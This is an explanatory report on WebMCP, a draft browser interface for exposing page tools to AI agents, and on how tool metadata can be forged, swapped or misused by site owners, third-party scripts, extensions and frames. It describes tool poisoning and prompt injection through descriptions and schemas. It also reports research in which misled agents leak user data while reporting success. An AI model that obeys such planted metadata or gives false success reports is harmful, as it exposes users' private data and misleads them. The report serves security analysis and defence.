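# Forged and altered tool metadata in WebMCP: risks to browser agents and ways to validate tools

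## What are browser-exposed tools, and what does an agent read from them?

A browser-exposed tool is a function that a web page offers to an AI agent, with a short record that describes the function. An agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal for its user, such as finding a flight or moving an appointment. An agent working in a browser can read the record, decide that the function suits its task and ask the browser to run it. The main interface for this is WebMCP, a draft browser API (a set of browser commands that a page's scripts can call). Engineers at Microsoft and Google edit the draft in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards.

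WebMCP takes its name and tool definition format from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI applications use to connect to tools that servers offer. In WebMCP, the page offers the tools instead. Brosset (2026) explained in a blog post on the proposal that the site's developer only has to write JavaScript functions, and the browser handles the exchange with the agent. The tool therefore runs in the user's open tab, with the user's login and the page's current state.

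### From clicks to tool calls

Without tools, an agent has to interpret a page from its appearance and code. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* describes how the agent fetches the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, and guesses what each button is for. The agent also takes screenshots, analyses them and calculates the coordinates for a simulated mouse click. An advertisement that loads late and pushes the layout down can break the sequence, and every screenshot adds delay and cost.

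Google Chrome Labs' demonstration page, *WebMCP*, compares the two methods on one booking widget, with a request to book a slot on Tuesday at 2pm. In one, the agent has to interpret some forty DOM nodes, while in the other it has three tools and books the slot by sending a tool name with a date, a time, a name and an email address. One developer quoted by InfoQ measured roughly 90% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) after moving a browser-testing set-up to WebMCP tools. This is a single early benchmark on software testing, not on shopping or travel, but a large reduction is plausible wherever tools replace repeated screenshots.

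Tools make agents more reliable because the website declares the purpose of a button or field, so the agent no longer has to review it to work that out, according to Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site for the browser. The agent relies on the site's description instead of its own inference. A dishonest page can also mislabel a button, but an agent that clicks has usually looked at what surrounds the button, such as the price next to it or the form above it. An agent that calls a tool can skip that step, although it can still use the site's other controls, according to Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026). The snapshot that a browser passes to its agent, called an observation in the draft, often includes screenshots as well as the list of tools.

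### The record of one tool

Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, Chrome's guide for developers, give a flight-booking tool as an example. It is an honest tool, and its record looks like this:

| Field | In the flight-booking tool | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| name | book_flight | The page |
| title | None | The page |
| description | "Book a flight for the user with confirmed flight details." | The page |
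| inputSchema | flightId (text) and passengers (a number), both required | The page |
| outputSchema | None | The page |
| readOnlyHint | False | The page |
| untrustedContentHint | False | The page |
| consequentialHint | True | The page |
| debugging | False | The page |
| origin | The site's address, such as https://example.com | The browser |
| execute | The code that makes the booking | The page, which keeps it |

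The name is the identifier that the agent uses to call the tool. The title is a label for people, which the browser can show in its own menus. If the page doesn't provide a title, the browser may display something else. The description is free text explaining to the model what the tool does and when to use it. InfoQ reports that Chrome's guidance recommends at most 500 characters for the description, as advice to developers who want their tools to work well.

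The inputSchema lists the arguments that the function expects, written in JSON Schema, a common notation for structured data. It can also contain prose. In the flight tool, the passengers argument has the description "Number of tickets to purchase", which the model reads along with everything else. The outputSchema, which Chrome supports from version 159, describes the result in the same way. Klepper and Beaufort advise leaving it off tools that change something, which is consistent with the flight tool not having one. Their weather tool has an outputSchema that specifies a number for the temperature and text for the conditions. An agent can compare the actual result with this schema and treat a mismatch as an error, so it can test this claim, at least, against the function's behaviour. The test covers only the shape of the result, so a weather tool that returned an invented temperature in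 the right format would pass.

Then come the annotations, which are yes-or-no claims about the tool:

- **readOnlyHint** means that the tool only reads and changes nothing. A flight search would set it to true. The hint comes from MCP, which introduced annotations in its specification of March 2025, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).
- **untrustedContentHint** means that the tool's output may contain material that the page's author doesn't vouch for, such as customer reviews, so the agent should handle it with more care.
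- **consequentialHint** marks an action that is significant or hard to reverse, such as a purchase or a deletion. An agent or browser can use it to decide when to stop and ask the user.
- **debugging** marks a tool meant for developers, so that ordinary agents can leave it out. The community group resolved to add it on 20 August 2026, as the minutes in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) record.

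All of these hints default to false. In a sample from Klepper and Beaufort, a to-do tool sets only two of the hints, but the browser returns a record with all four filled in. An agent reading "consequentialHint: false" therefore can't tell whether the page's developer chose that value or never set it. The default is cautious for readOnlyHint, since the agent should then assume that the tool may change something, but permissive for consequentialHint and untrustedContentHint.

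The origin and the execute function differ from the other entries in the table. The origin is the scheme, host and port of the address of the document that registered the tool. The browser fills it in, so the page can't simply type in another site's address. The execute function carries out the tool's task, and the agent never reads it. When the agent calls the tool, the browser runs the function inside the page, and the agent gets back whatever the function returns. In the flight example, that is a sentence confirming the booking, which the page also writes.

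So the agent chooses a tool by its description and then sets off code that it hasn't seen. Nothing in the draft connects the two. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, the draft specification itself, sets out step by step what the browser does when a page registers a tool, and the checks concern form and permission:

- The name must have between 1 and 128 characters, drawn from unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and full stops, and no other tool in the document may already hold it.
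- The description must not be empty.
- The browser must be able to convert the input schema to JSON text.
- The document must be active and have permission to offer tools.

No step runs the function or compares its code with the description. A function that cancelled all of a customer's bookings could be registered as book_flight, with readOnlyHint set to true, and meet all of these conditions. A browser probably could not do much better by inspecting the code alone, because a booking function typically sends a request to the airline's server, and the browser cannot observe what the server does.

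### Two interfaces and three kinds of agent

A developer can write a tool in two ways. With the imperative interface, a script in the page calls registerTool and passes it the fields above. With the declarative interface, the developer adds a few attributes to an ordinary HTML form. InfoQ's example is a flight-search form with one attribute for the tool's name and another for its description. The browser derives the input schema from the form's fields, and running the tool fills in the form. The schema is therefore tied to controls that exist on the page, whereas a schema written in a script may not be. The name and description are free text in both interfaces, and the page still decides where a declarative tool's form sends its data.

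According to Microsoft, the agent that reads the record can be built into the browser, installed by the user as an extension, or included in the page itself, like a shop's chat assistant. A built-in agent works from the observation the browser gives it and doesn't run scripts in the page. An in-page agent calls getTools, which by default returns only tools from the agent's own origin. The risks differ because a shop's assistant mostly reads tools the shop wrote, while a built-in agent or an extension follows its user from site to site and reads tools from pages that neither the user nor the agent's maker has any reason to trust.

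### Origins, third-party scripts and prompt injection

Browsers separate sites by origin, so a script running in one origin normally can't read a page from another. But most commercial pages load third-party scripts, which are code from other firms for counting visitors, showing advertisements or opening a chat window. These scripts run with the page's own origin and powers. If an advertising script on an airline's page registers a tool, the record shows the airline's origin, just as it would for the airline's own tool. Any script in the page can therefore write tool metadata. An iframe, however, is a separate document displayed inside the page, and it keeps its own origin. If that origin differs from the outer page's, the iframe can't register tools unless the outer page gives permission.

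Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them instead of the user's. It works because a language model receives instructions and other content as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The injected instructions can be in a web page, an email, a product review or a tool's description.

The companies promoting WebMCP don't quite agree on whether tools make prompt injection more or less of a risk. Google Chrome Labs lists vulnerability to prompt injection among the faults of the old method and presents tools as more secure. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that site tools may expose functions not otherwise present on the page and bring "novel risks including data exfiltration and prompt injection" (exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of the user's data to someone else). OpenAI's caution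 seems better founded. Tools may well reduce how much page text an agent reads, but a tool's description is still text from the page, and it appears where the model looks for guidance on what to do next.

False metadata can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. Describing a function that buys a ticket as "shows the price" is enough to make an agent act wrongly. The description misleads the agent before the call, while it is choosing a tool. Malicious text in a tool's output reaches the agent after the call, and can come from a tool whose metadata is entirely true. For example, a hotel site may offer an accurately described tool for reading guest reviews, and a stranger may have planted instructions in one of the reviews. The purpose of untrustedContentHint is to flag this second problem, which affects every agent that reads the web and is not the subject here.

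### Where WebMCP stands in December 2026

WebMCP is still a draft, and the Web Machine Learning Community Group says it is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. The group's chair, Anssi Kostiainen, reported in June 2026 that a move to a formal working group was under way (minutes, W3C, 2026), but Microsoft's documentation of 2 December still lists WebMCP as a community group proposal. Reviews by W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups were open in August. Dominic Farolino, a participant in the group's WebMCP work, said then that security was one of the biggest sticking points, partly because newcomers confuse the proposal with other features. Johann Hofmann, another participant, reported progress on WebMCP's draft threat model.

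Chrome and Edge offer WebMCP through origin trials, which let sites sign up for a token that turns on an experimental feature for a limited time. Chrome's trial began with version 149. A May 2026 notice from Chromestatus, the Chromium project's tracker of browser features, listed version 156 as the estimated end of the trial and 157 as the release. Chrome's guide of 26 November still links to a trial while describing features for versions 159 and 160, so the estimate appears to have slipped. Edge supports testing from version 159. The May notice listed no position from the makers of the Firefox and Safari engines.

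ChatGPT is the best-documented agent that uses WebMCP. OpenAI calls the feature "site tools" and offers it only in the built-in browser of the ChatGPT desktop app, not in Chrome. An arrow in the address bar opens a list of the page's tools, which shows whether each can read information or make changes. ChatGPT doesn't currently support tools that come only from embedded content. At launch, the feature was available in ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser*. Other software, including the command-line program agent-browser and some Chrome extensions, reads the same records.

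These agents differ in how much they trust the records. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI treats tool definitions from websites as untrusted, and ChatGPT reviews each tool before calling it. Google's example extension, which shows developers how an agent might use WebMCP, always trusts the annotations.

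## How does a tool appear, change and disappear while a page is open?

A tool exists only while its page is open, and the page's scripts can add and remove it many times. A shop's page might start with a search tool, add a checkout tool once the basket has something in it, and remove both when the customer opens the help pages. Scripts can make these changes at any moment, including while an agent is deciding what to do.

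### Registration

A tool appears when a script calls registerTool or when the page gains a form with tool attributes. For registerTool, the draft by the Web Machine Learning Community Group, as it stood in May 2026, prescribes this order of steps:

1. The browser checks the document's status and permission.
2. It looks up the name in the document's list of tools and refuses the registration if another tool already holds it.
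3. It makes the remaining checks on the name and description.
4. It converts the input schema to JSON text and records the hints.
5. If the script supplied an AbortSignal, a standard JavaScript object for cancelling things, the browser ties the tool's removal to it. If the signal has already fired, the browser skips the registration.
6. If the script listed other origins whose documents may see the tool, the browser checks that each is a secure address.
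7. The browser stores the record and notifies the documents that may see the tool.

Because of the second step, a script can't overwrite a tool by registering another under the same name. The browser refuses whichever of two book_flight tools is registered second, without determining which is the airline's own, so a hostile script can claim the name by registering first. The same rule applies to forms. In one of the shared tests that browser makers run, available on Mozilla's code-search site Searchfox, two forms claim one name and only the first becomes a tool. Chrome enforces the rule twice, according to the source code of Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge. The process that runs the page should refuse the duplicate, and if one gets through, the main browser process shuts the page's process down.

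The rule covers a single document. An iframe has its own list, so one tab can contain two tools called checkout, one from the shop and one from an embedded payment page. getTools returns each tool's origin and the window it came from, so a caller can tell the two apart by checking those details as well as the name. The community group resolved on 19 March 2026 to work out a solution for such collisions, according to meeting minutes published by W3C.

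The May text also had a small flaw in the order of its steps. The browser checks the tool's name in step 2 but doesn't store the tool until step 7. In between, it converts the schema to JSON, which can run code that the page supplies. That code could register a second tool under the same name, which step 7 would then overwrite. An attacker would gain little, since the same script writes both tools. Searchfox now lists a shared test for this case.

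### What can change after registration

WebMCP has no command for editing a registered tool. The browser copies the metadata at registration, and two of the shared tests check that getTools returns the schema and annotations as they were then. To change a tool's description, a script has to remove the tool and register it again.

Form tools are less fixed, because their schema follows the form's fields, which the page can add or delete. To account for these changes, the browser updates the schema each time it collects the page's content for an agent, according to the Chromium change description *Add beginnings of declarative WebMCP (1/N)*. A page can therefore add a request for a passport number to a form tool without registering the tool again.

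The function behind a tool can also change its behaviour while the record stays the same. The browser stores a reference to the function, but the function can read variables and call other functions that the page's scripts can change. A tool described as "adds the item to the basket" could do that at first and later place an order instead, with no change to the record or the list of tools. Developers of honest sites mostly worry about the reverse problem, in which a function keeps values from registration, such as an old basket, and acts on them later. According to the W3C minutes, Dominic Farolino told the community group in June 2026 that participants were still trying to identify the concrete issue with these "stale closures".

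### Removal, and calls that are still running

A script passes an AbortController's AbortSignal to registerTool and keeps the controller. When the script later calls abort on the controller, the signal fires and the browser deletes the tool from the document's list. One controller can serve many tools. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP API updates* (November 2026) gives the example of a single-page application, a site that swaps its content without loading a new document. When the user moves to another view, the site removes all the old view's tools with one call and registers the new ones.

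Before Chrome 153, removing a tool also cancelled any call to it that was still running. The call now continues, which Klepper and Beaufort say is meant to prevent side effects in component frameworks, libraries that build a page from parts and discard a part, along with its tools, when it leaves the screen. For instance, a tool that closes its own dialog box might otherwise cancel itself halfway through. *WebMCP executeTool with Unregistered Cross-Origin Tool*, a shared test in web-platform-tests, specifies that the tool disappears from getTools but the caller still receives the result. Form tools partly keep the older rule. If the page removes the form while a call is waiting for someone to submit it, the browser cancels the call.

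So a tool can still be running after it is unregistered. An agent that sees book_flight disappear from the list can't conclude that the booking has stopped. To try to stop it, the agent has to cancel the call, but the browser only passes the cancellation to the page's function. The function may ignore it, or may already have sent the request to the airline.

A document's tools disappear when the document is destroyed. If the user follows a link to a new page, the new document starts with an empty tool list, even on the same site. In a single-page application, the document stays, so its tools remain until a script removes them. When Chrome destroys a document, it cancels pending calls to that document's tools. However, according to a note in the Chromium source, in August 2026 Chrome's developers had not yet written the step that notifies other documents that the tools are gone. A page could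 therefore fail to detect that an embedded iframe's tools had disappeared unless it requested the list again.

Sometimes a tool itself loads a new page, as a search form does when it opens a page of results. Chrome's built-in agent can then take the tool's result from the new document if it has the same origin as the old one, as another file from Chromium (2026) shows. If the origin is different, Chrome's developer tools report an error instead, according to the code from Chromium (2026) that connects them to WebMCP.

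### How removal came to need a controller

Early versions of WebMCP let any script on a page remove or replace any tool. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft from around February 2026 had four methods: registerTool added a tool, unregisterTool removed one by name, clearContext removed them all, and provideContext replaced them with a new set. An advertising script on an airline's page could have deleted the booking tool if it knew the tool's name, or replaced the whole list without knowing any names.

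An issue about provideContext overwriting other tools led the group to agree that nobody should be able to unregister a tool that they hadn't registered. Three designs for this were on the table at the meeting of 19 March:

- unregisterTool would take the whole tool definition in place of the name, and the browser would compare it with the stored one, field by field.
- The page would create a special Tool object and use it both to register and to unregister.
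- registerTool would return a token that could remove the tool.

The first design would have stopped most other scripts from removing a tool, because the definition includes the tool's function, to which they normally have no reference. Brandon Walderman objected that developers often write the definition directly into the call and keep no reference to it, so they would struggle to remove their own tools. Victor Huang expected removal to be common in single-page shops and asked whether the group was overcomplicating the design. According to W3C's minutes, the group adopted the first design anyway, on the understanding that it would change course if developers ran into trouble.

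By May the draft had no unregisterTool method, and sites removed tools through the AbortSignal. This change serves the purpose agreed in March, because a script can't fire the signal without the controller. Developers also no longer have to keep the whole tool definition. But the controller is an ordinary JavaScript object, and if the site's code leaves it in a variable that other scripts on the page can reach, those scripts can remove the tool as easily as before.

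The way scripts reach the interface has also changed. In the May draft, they used navigator, an object that a blank starting page and the real page after it can share, so the draft needed a special rule to keep the two pages' tools apart. In July, Farolino removed that route in favour of document.modelContext (Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 61186*), so each tool list is now attached to the document that owns it. Security advice written in early 2026 may therefore describe methods and weaknesses that Chrome no longer has.

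### How an agent learns of a change

When a script adds or removes a tool, the browser sends a toolchange event to the documents in the tab that are allowed to see that tool. The event doesn't include what changed, so a listener has to call getTools again to find out. A helper function in the shared tests, displayed by Searchfox, waits for a new tool this way.

Listeners may not receive the toolchange event promptly. Browsers keep several queues of pending work for a page, and toolchange has its own queue. The draft warns that the timing of the event relative to other tasks "cannot be relied upon". In its example, a script registers a tool and then sets a timer. The outer page always receives toolchange before the iframe does, but the timer's task may run before, between or after the two events. A script can also remove a tool and immediately register another under the same name. Under the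 May rules, both steps would be complete before any listener ran, so a listener that compared only the names would not detect the replacement.

A browser's built-in agent depends instead on observations from the browser. To make an observation, the browser copies the tools from each document in the tab and stores them under an internal identifier for that document. The draft's procedure for this doesn't apply the list of permitted origins from step 6, so a tool that one frame hides from the others still reaches the built-in agent.

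The draft lets each browser decide when to take an observation, though browsers are expected to do so mostly while the user is talking to the agent with a page in view. The draft does not require the browser to take a new observation when a tool changes.

Agents can miss newly registered tools even on honest sites. In a March 2026 discussion post, *Feedback from a complex SaaS*, a developer described a business application made up of several smaller apps that load as the user moves around. The developer wrote a tool that takes the agent to the right app, which then registers its own tools. Chrome's WebMCP extension, connected to Google's Gemini model, reached the right app but then got stuck because it didn't pick up newly registered tools while it was still processing a prompt.

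### The gap between checking a tool and using it

In that case the agent missed a tool that had appeared. It can equally keep relying on one that has gone. Suppose that a user asks an agent to book a flight on an airline's page:

| Step | The agent | The page |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Receives a snapshot that lists book_flight, with its description and schema | Runs as usual |
| Plan | Reads the description, judges the tool suitable and fills in the flight and the number of passengers | Keeps running its scripts |
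| Tool changes | Still holds the old record | Removes book_flight and registers a different tool under the same name |
| Call | Asks for book_flight with the arguments it prepared | Runs whichever function the browser finds |

The draft specifies that the browser's agent runs in parallel with the page, so the page keeps running while the agent plans. A language model may need several seconds to plan a step, and longer if it asks the user a question first, whereas a script can swap a tool in a few thousandths of a second. The record the agent examined in the second row then no longer describes the tool, however carefully the agent examined it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

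The change needn't be hostile. The airline's page might have switched from single to return tickets and registered a new book_flight to match. The agent would then send arguments meant for the old tool, and if the new one accepted them, the customer could get the wrong ticket.

### Does a call reach the tool that the agent read?

How much the gap matters depends on how the browser finds the tool. If the browser looks up the tool by name alone, the new book_flight receives the call. If it looks up the tool by the specific registration the agent read, the call fails and the agent can look again.

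The shared tests now require the safer behaviour for agents that run in a page or an extension. These agents get a tool object from getTools and pass it to executeTool. As of November 2026, the list of WebMCP tests on Searchfox includes one titled "executeTool() on a stale Tool does not hit a re-registered tool". A browser that passes this test ties the object to one registration, even if a later tool has the same name.

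Chrome used to work differently. In August, when a script in one document called a tool in another, the browser looked up the tool by frame, expected origin and name, according to the Chromium source. The origin check caught cases where a different site had since loaded in the frame, but a new tool with the old name in the same document would have matched on all three. The requirement in the tests is therefore a safer guide to where WebMCP is heading than to what every installed version of Chrome does.

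Chrome's built-in agent ties each call to the identifier of one document, so a call can't reach a page that has loaded in the meantime. But in June 2026 the code that makes the call inside the page, Chromium (2025), passed on only the tool's name and the arguments, and its own validation step approved every call. The code returned the tool's description, schema and read-only hint with the result, so the agent might notice a swap afterwards, but that would be too late for a purchase.

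Chrome could make an earlier check at an existing step. Just before its agent carries out any action, a Chromium component compares the plan with the page as the agent last observed it, and stops the action if the comparison fails. For page tools, the component first checks whether the tab still exists. In the relevant Chromium file, a separate, earlier validation step contains only the comment "No browser-side validation yet". To be certain that a tool hasn't changed, an agent can't rely on its name and has to compare the tool's current record with the one it read earlier before making the call.

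### Who decides when a page's tools are ready?

An agent can also read the list too early. Many sites fetch part of their code after the page has loaded, so a snapshot taken in the first second may contain only two of a site's ten tools. At the June meeting, Farolino described a wish to let sites announce their tools before the scripts that register them have run.

Chrome 160 added a simpler remedy in November 2026, a method called waitForToolsUntil. The page passes it a promise, JavaScript's object for work that will finish later, and browser agents wait until the promise settles before they read the page's tools. If a page calls the method several times, agents wait for all of the promises. Chrome stops waiting after 10 seconds so that a promise that never settles can't block an agent indefinitely. When a new page loads, the agent has no way to detect whether the page will still call waitForToolsUntil,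 so the browser also needs a cutoff for how long to wait for a call.

A promise settles whether its work succeeds or fails, and in Chrome's examples it settles once every registration has done one or the other. "Ready" therefore means that the page has finished trying to register its tools, and the list may still lack a tool that the browser refused to register. The method also wouldn't have helped the developer with the business application, because that agent failed to read the list a second time.

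The page makes this declaration about itself, and the browser can't independently confirm it. Chrome's documentation reports no experiments with false signals, so the possible effects described here are inferred from these rules. A hostile page could let its promise settle early, so that the agent reads a harmless list, and then register or swap tools. It could also delay the promise to keep the agent waiting until its chosen tools are in place. A third-party script on an honest site could probably delay the agent too, because it can call the same method as the site's own code. It could use up the 10 seconds, but it couldn't cut the site's wait short, since the agent waits for every promise.

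A false signal gives a script no new power over the tools themselves. The script can't use it to remove another script's tool, take a name already in use, change the origin that the browser records, or delay an agent beyond the time limit. Even a truthful signal doesn't lock the list, so a page can declare its tools ready, wait for the agent to read them, and then replace one.

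## Who can forge or alter a tool, and what does that add to control of the page?

To forge or replace a tool, an attacker has to get code or markup into a page the agent visits. The site's owner can do that at any time, and so can a company whose script the site loads or the maker of an extension the user has installed. In some cases, whoever controls an embedded frame or a stranger who posts text on the site can do it too. These attackers start with very different powers, so some gain far more from a forged tool than others.

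### The site's owner

A site owner can deceive agents without breaking into anything, by registering a tool with a false description, which passes the browser's checks. A fake airline site can't offer tools under the real airline's origin, but this helps only if the agent or the user knows the real address. Restricting the agent to chosen domains doesn't help if the owner of one of them is dishonest. The documentation for agent-browser warns that its domain filters don't stop a page from misdescribing what a tool does.

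An owner can also misuse a tool without stating anything false. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides for the W3C group, gives the example of a shop with a search tool for dresses. In the harmless version, the agent fills in a size and a price. Another version adds fields for age, location and pregnancy. An agent that knows these facts may supply them, and the shop can then build a profile of an anonymous visitor who never agreed to it. Huang took the setting from WebMCP's documentation, where the user doesn't mention a dress size and the agent supplies it from stored personal details.

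### Third-party scripts

In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker has compromised a script that the victim's site loads, for example from an advertising company or a content delivery network (a service that supplies shared files to many sites). Such a script can register tools without further permission.

WebMCP's defaults normally stop the script from replacing or removing tools that the site has already registered. But the script can still register its own tools under the site's origin, or register a tool name there before the site does.

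The permission to offer tools applies to a whole document, not to single scripts, so it doesn't stop a hostile script in the page from registering its own. According to Chrome's WebMCP overview (2026), ordinary top-level pages have this permission by default. Once WebMCP no longer requires a trial token, a hostile script could register tools even on a site whose owner has never heard of WebMCP. An agent that found these tools would have no genuine ones to compare them with.

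### Cloudflare's script

Many honest tools reach the page by the same route. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for a large number of websites, offers a developer preview that adds WebMCP tools to its customers' pages. Rowe, in *Give any website a WebMCP interface*, explains how it works:

1. The customer turns on a setting in Cloudflare's dashboard.
2. Cloudflare's servers add one line to each HTML page on its way to the visitor.
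3. That line loads a script called the bridge, which registers tools in groups called packs.

One pack reads the records that some images carry about who made them and with what software. The other pack fetches the tool list from the site's own MCP server and registers a copy of each tool in the page, with the name, description and input schema unchanged. When an agent calls one of these copies, the bridge forwards the call to the server using the visitor's existing login session. Both packs are on by default once the customer turns on the setting.

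When a site owner asks Cloudflare to add tools, Cloudflare's code registers them under the site's origin and can act with the visitor's login. A compromised advertising script would work the same way, but without the owner's consent, and the tool's record has no field for that consent.

If agents refused every tool that the site's own developers hadn't written, Cloudflare's customers would lose the tools they had turned on. Shops on large platforms could lose theirs too. In *Incubation* (2026), the public record of a review by W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), Yoav Weiss describes deploying WebMCP to a large number of storefronts. The tools on Shopify's storefronts search the catalogue, show product variants and manage orders, and individual merchants presumably wrote none of them.

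Judging a script by the address it comes from wouldn't work well either. Cloudflare delivers the bridge from the customer's own address, so the bridge would be treated as the site's code, and so would anything an attacker put in that file. A legitimate chat widget that loads from its supplier's address would fail the test.

### Browser extensions

An extension can alter a page if the user has installed it and granted it host permissions, which let it work on the pages of particular sites or of all sites. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* quotes Chrome's guidance that such extensions can run their own JavaScript in the page "even without WebMCP". WebMCP's defaults do not restrict them further. If an extension registered a tool in an airline's page, the tool would appear to be the airline's.

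Some extensions are agents. A malicious one doesn't need to forge tools, because it already receives the user's requests and chooses which tools to call.

### Frames from other origins

WebMCP's defaults are strongest against embedded frames. An embedded frame needs the outer page's permission to register tools, and even then scripts on the outer page can't see those tools unless both sides opt in.

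The remaining risk comes from partners that the outer page has trusted. An airline might give this permission to a hotel-booking frame, and an attacker might later take over the hotel company's server. A built-in agent would then receive the attacker's tools alongside the airline's, with only the origin to distinguish them. Sharing tools in the other direction is also risky. Chrome (2026) warns site developers that even a read-only tool, such as one that lists a customer's favourite products, can reveal personal information to any origin allowed to call it.

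### People who can insert HTML or text

Many sites let users post formatted text and filter out any scripts in it, but a form tool needs no script. If a site's filter lets forms and unfamiliar attributes through, someone could post a tool in a comment, and it would carry the site's origin. A strict filter that permits only a short list of tags would remove the tool. This risk follows from WebMCP's rules. Lee and colleagues didn't test it; their attacker always controls a script.

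Legitimate form tools are still rare. Dominic Farolino told the W3C TAG in August 2026 that developers in Chrome's trial had registered tools by script about 172 million times, compared with about 20,000 times with forms. For now, an agent could therefore treat form tools with extra suspicion without disrupting many legitimate ones.

Some attackers can insert only plain text. If a marketplace includes product names from its database in a tool's description, a seller could write instructions to the agent in a product name. With Cloudflare's second pack, anyone who can edit the tool list on the site's MCP server can similarly change what visitors' agents read without altering the page. The hint for untrusted content covers only a tool's output, so an honest site has no standard way to mark a description as partly written by third parties.

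### The objection that the page is already lost

A hostile script can already read and change everything the page displays, send the data to another server, and submit the page's forms while the user is logged in. One view is that an attacker with that much control has no use for a forged tool.

Chrome's remark about extensions is a version of this objection. James Garbutt made the related point to the W3C group in December 2025 that an agent can already write a script and inject it into a page, and that this can be as destructive as a tool. Brandon Walderman agreed that this was possible but replied, according to W3C's minutes, that few people would do it in everyday browsing and that the browser could protect everyone else.

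The objection leaves out the information that the agent brings to the page. In the slides, Huang assumes that an agent can have the user's identity, browsing history and payment details, as well as material from several other websites. A script on the page can't read any of this unless it appears there. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to a hospital appointment and to take the date from an email. The email never appears on the airline's page, but if a forged tool has a field called "reason for travel", the agent may fill it in with the details of the appointment.

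The agent can also act on other sites, whereas the browser normally confines a script to its own origin. Chrome (2026) warns agent developers that a tool's description may contain instructions to leak data or take unauthorised actions, with worse consequences when the user is logged in. Huang mentions that an attack from another site could target a bank's password-reset tool. Chrome advises developers to let the agent interact only with origins relevant to the user's task. During a flight booking, this would keep the agent from using the bank's tools, but it wouldn't stop the agent from giving the airline's page too much information.

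A forged tool may also leave the user with a false report of success. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, agents misled by a tool's description still completed most of their tasks while data went to the attacker. Scripts that steal card numbers also tend to leave the checkout working, so this is only partly new. But a user who has delegated the task may never look at the page and may have only the agent's report to rely on. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice the theft.

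Their results also don't show how much the attacker gained beyond what a script could have taken. They counted an attack as successful when the agent called the malicious tool and task-related data reached the attacker. The script may already have been able to read some of that data, such as sales figures returned by the page's own tools.

### Compared with an agent that clicks

The comparison so far has been with a hostile script on a page that no agent visits. An agent that works by clicking and typing also brings the user's data, and a hostile script can mislead it with a false label or an extra form field. Farolino told the W3C TAG in August that a careless agent could type a social security number into a pizza site's form, so the agent and the browser have to provide the protection whether or not WebMCP exists.

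Matthew Atkinson, a TAG reviewer, replied that building WebMCP into the web platform with these problems unresolved would make the situation worse. He also pointed out that agents can call tools the user can't see. Sarah Drasner, who supported WebMCP in the discussion, said that agents already read pages and encounter prompt injection there, and that reviewers should compare what happens with and without WebMCP. Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark favouring WebMCP, argued that an agent using tools reads less untrusted page content and that a dedicated interface is easier to monitor.

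Farolino is right that removing WebMCP wouldn't make agents safe. Atkinson's point about visibility is also sound, since a user watching the screen might notice a pizza order form with a field for a social security number but wouldn't see the same field in a tool's schema. It is an open question which effect is larger. Lee and colleagues compared their attacks with a page that had no malicious tool, not with an agent clicking through a page that the same attacker controlled.

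The objection therefore applies to some attackers much more than to others:

| Attacker | Access without a forged tool | What a forged tool could add | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site's owner | The page and the user's account on that site | Data that the agent brings, and actions on other sites | Only for data and actions on the owner's site |
| Compromised third-party script | The page and the user's login session there | The same | Only for data and actions on that site |
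| Extension with access to one site | The pages of that site | The same | Only for data and actions on that site |
| Extension with access to all sites | Every page the user opens | The user's request and whatever else the agent remembers | Mostly |
| Frame from another origin, with permission to offer tools | Its own content | Data and tasks that the user meant for the outer site | No |
| Someone who can insert text or HTML but not scripts | What they posted | A way to influence the agent and perhaps receive its data | No |

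If someone who inserts HTML also gets a script past the site's filter, they have the same powers as a compromised third-party script.

### What the W3C group has said about false metadata

The W3C group knew about these problems as early as November 2025, when Huang's slides listed malicious metadata first among the routes for prompt injection. MCP developers call this tool poisoning. Huang's example is a weather tool whose name includes an instruction to reveal the user's location. The current draft does not allow that name, because it contains spaces and angle brackets, but it allows the same words as a description.

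Huang treated misstated purpose separately. A shop's finalizeCart tool might show the basket or complete the purchase, and an agent that guesses wrongly could buy something the user only wanted to look at. Huang asked whether the agent or the site would then be responsible. According to a note on the slide, this isn't really a security concern. That is reasonable for an honest misunderstanding, but a dishonest shop could deliberately choose an ambiguous name and blame the agent for the sale.

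In a comment to W3C's security group, Jones quoted the WebMCP documents, which acknowledged that there is "no guarantee" that a tool's declared intent matches its behaviour. He worried that an agent could order goods on his credit card, and asked for a separate layer to test the results against the intent.

By December 2025 the group had added a security document by Huang to its repository. At that month's meeting, Huang estimated that the group had identified 70–80% of the threats. The minutes also record a concern about permission prompts, that malicious sites could exploit having their own text shown in the browser's trusted dialogs. A false description could then deceive the user as well as the model. Huang added that tools can't be checked beforehand because pages register them dynamically.

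Turning this document into firm requirements took longer. In February 2026, Johann Hofmann (2026) recommended it on W3C's security mailing list as a good account of the main risks. Di Maio objected on another W3C list that the document was separate from the specification, and that no product could promise security compliance until the specification defined it. According to minutes from W3C (2026), there was still no formal threat model in May, and Hofmann suggested moving Huang's text into the specification as a starting point. The group approved its security and privacy material in June and sent WebMCP out for review.

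### Reviews from outside the group

Grigsby's *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (2026) reports that the team behind WebKit, Safari's engine, came out against WebMCP in June. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the team's objection that an agent still chooses a tool by a name and description that are "ambiguous and unverifiable". WebKit would rather improve HTML and ARIA, the labels that screen readers use. A dishonest page can also put false labels on its buttons, so this wouldn't make a site's claims verifiable, but it would keep the agent's information closer to what users can see or hear.

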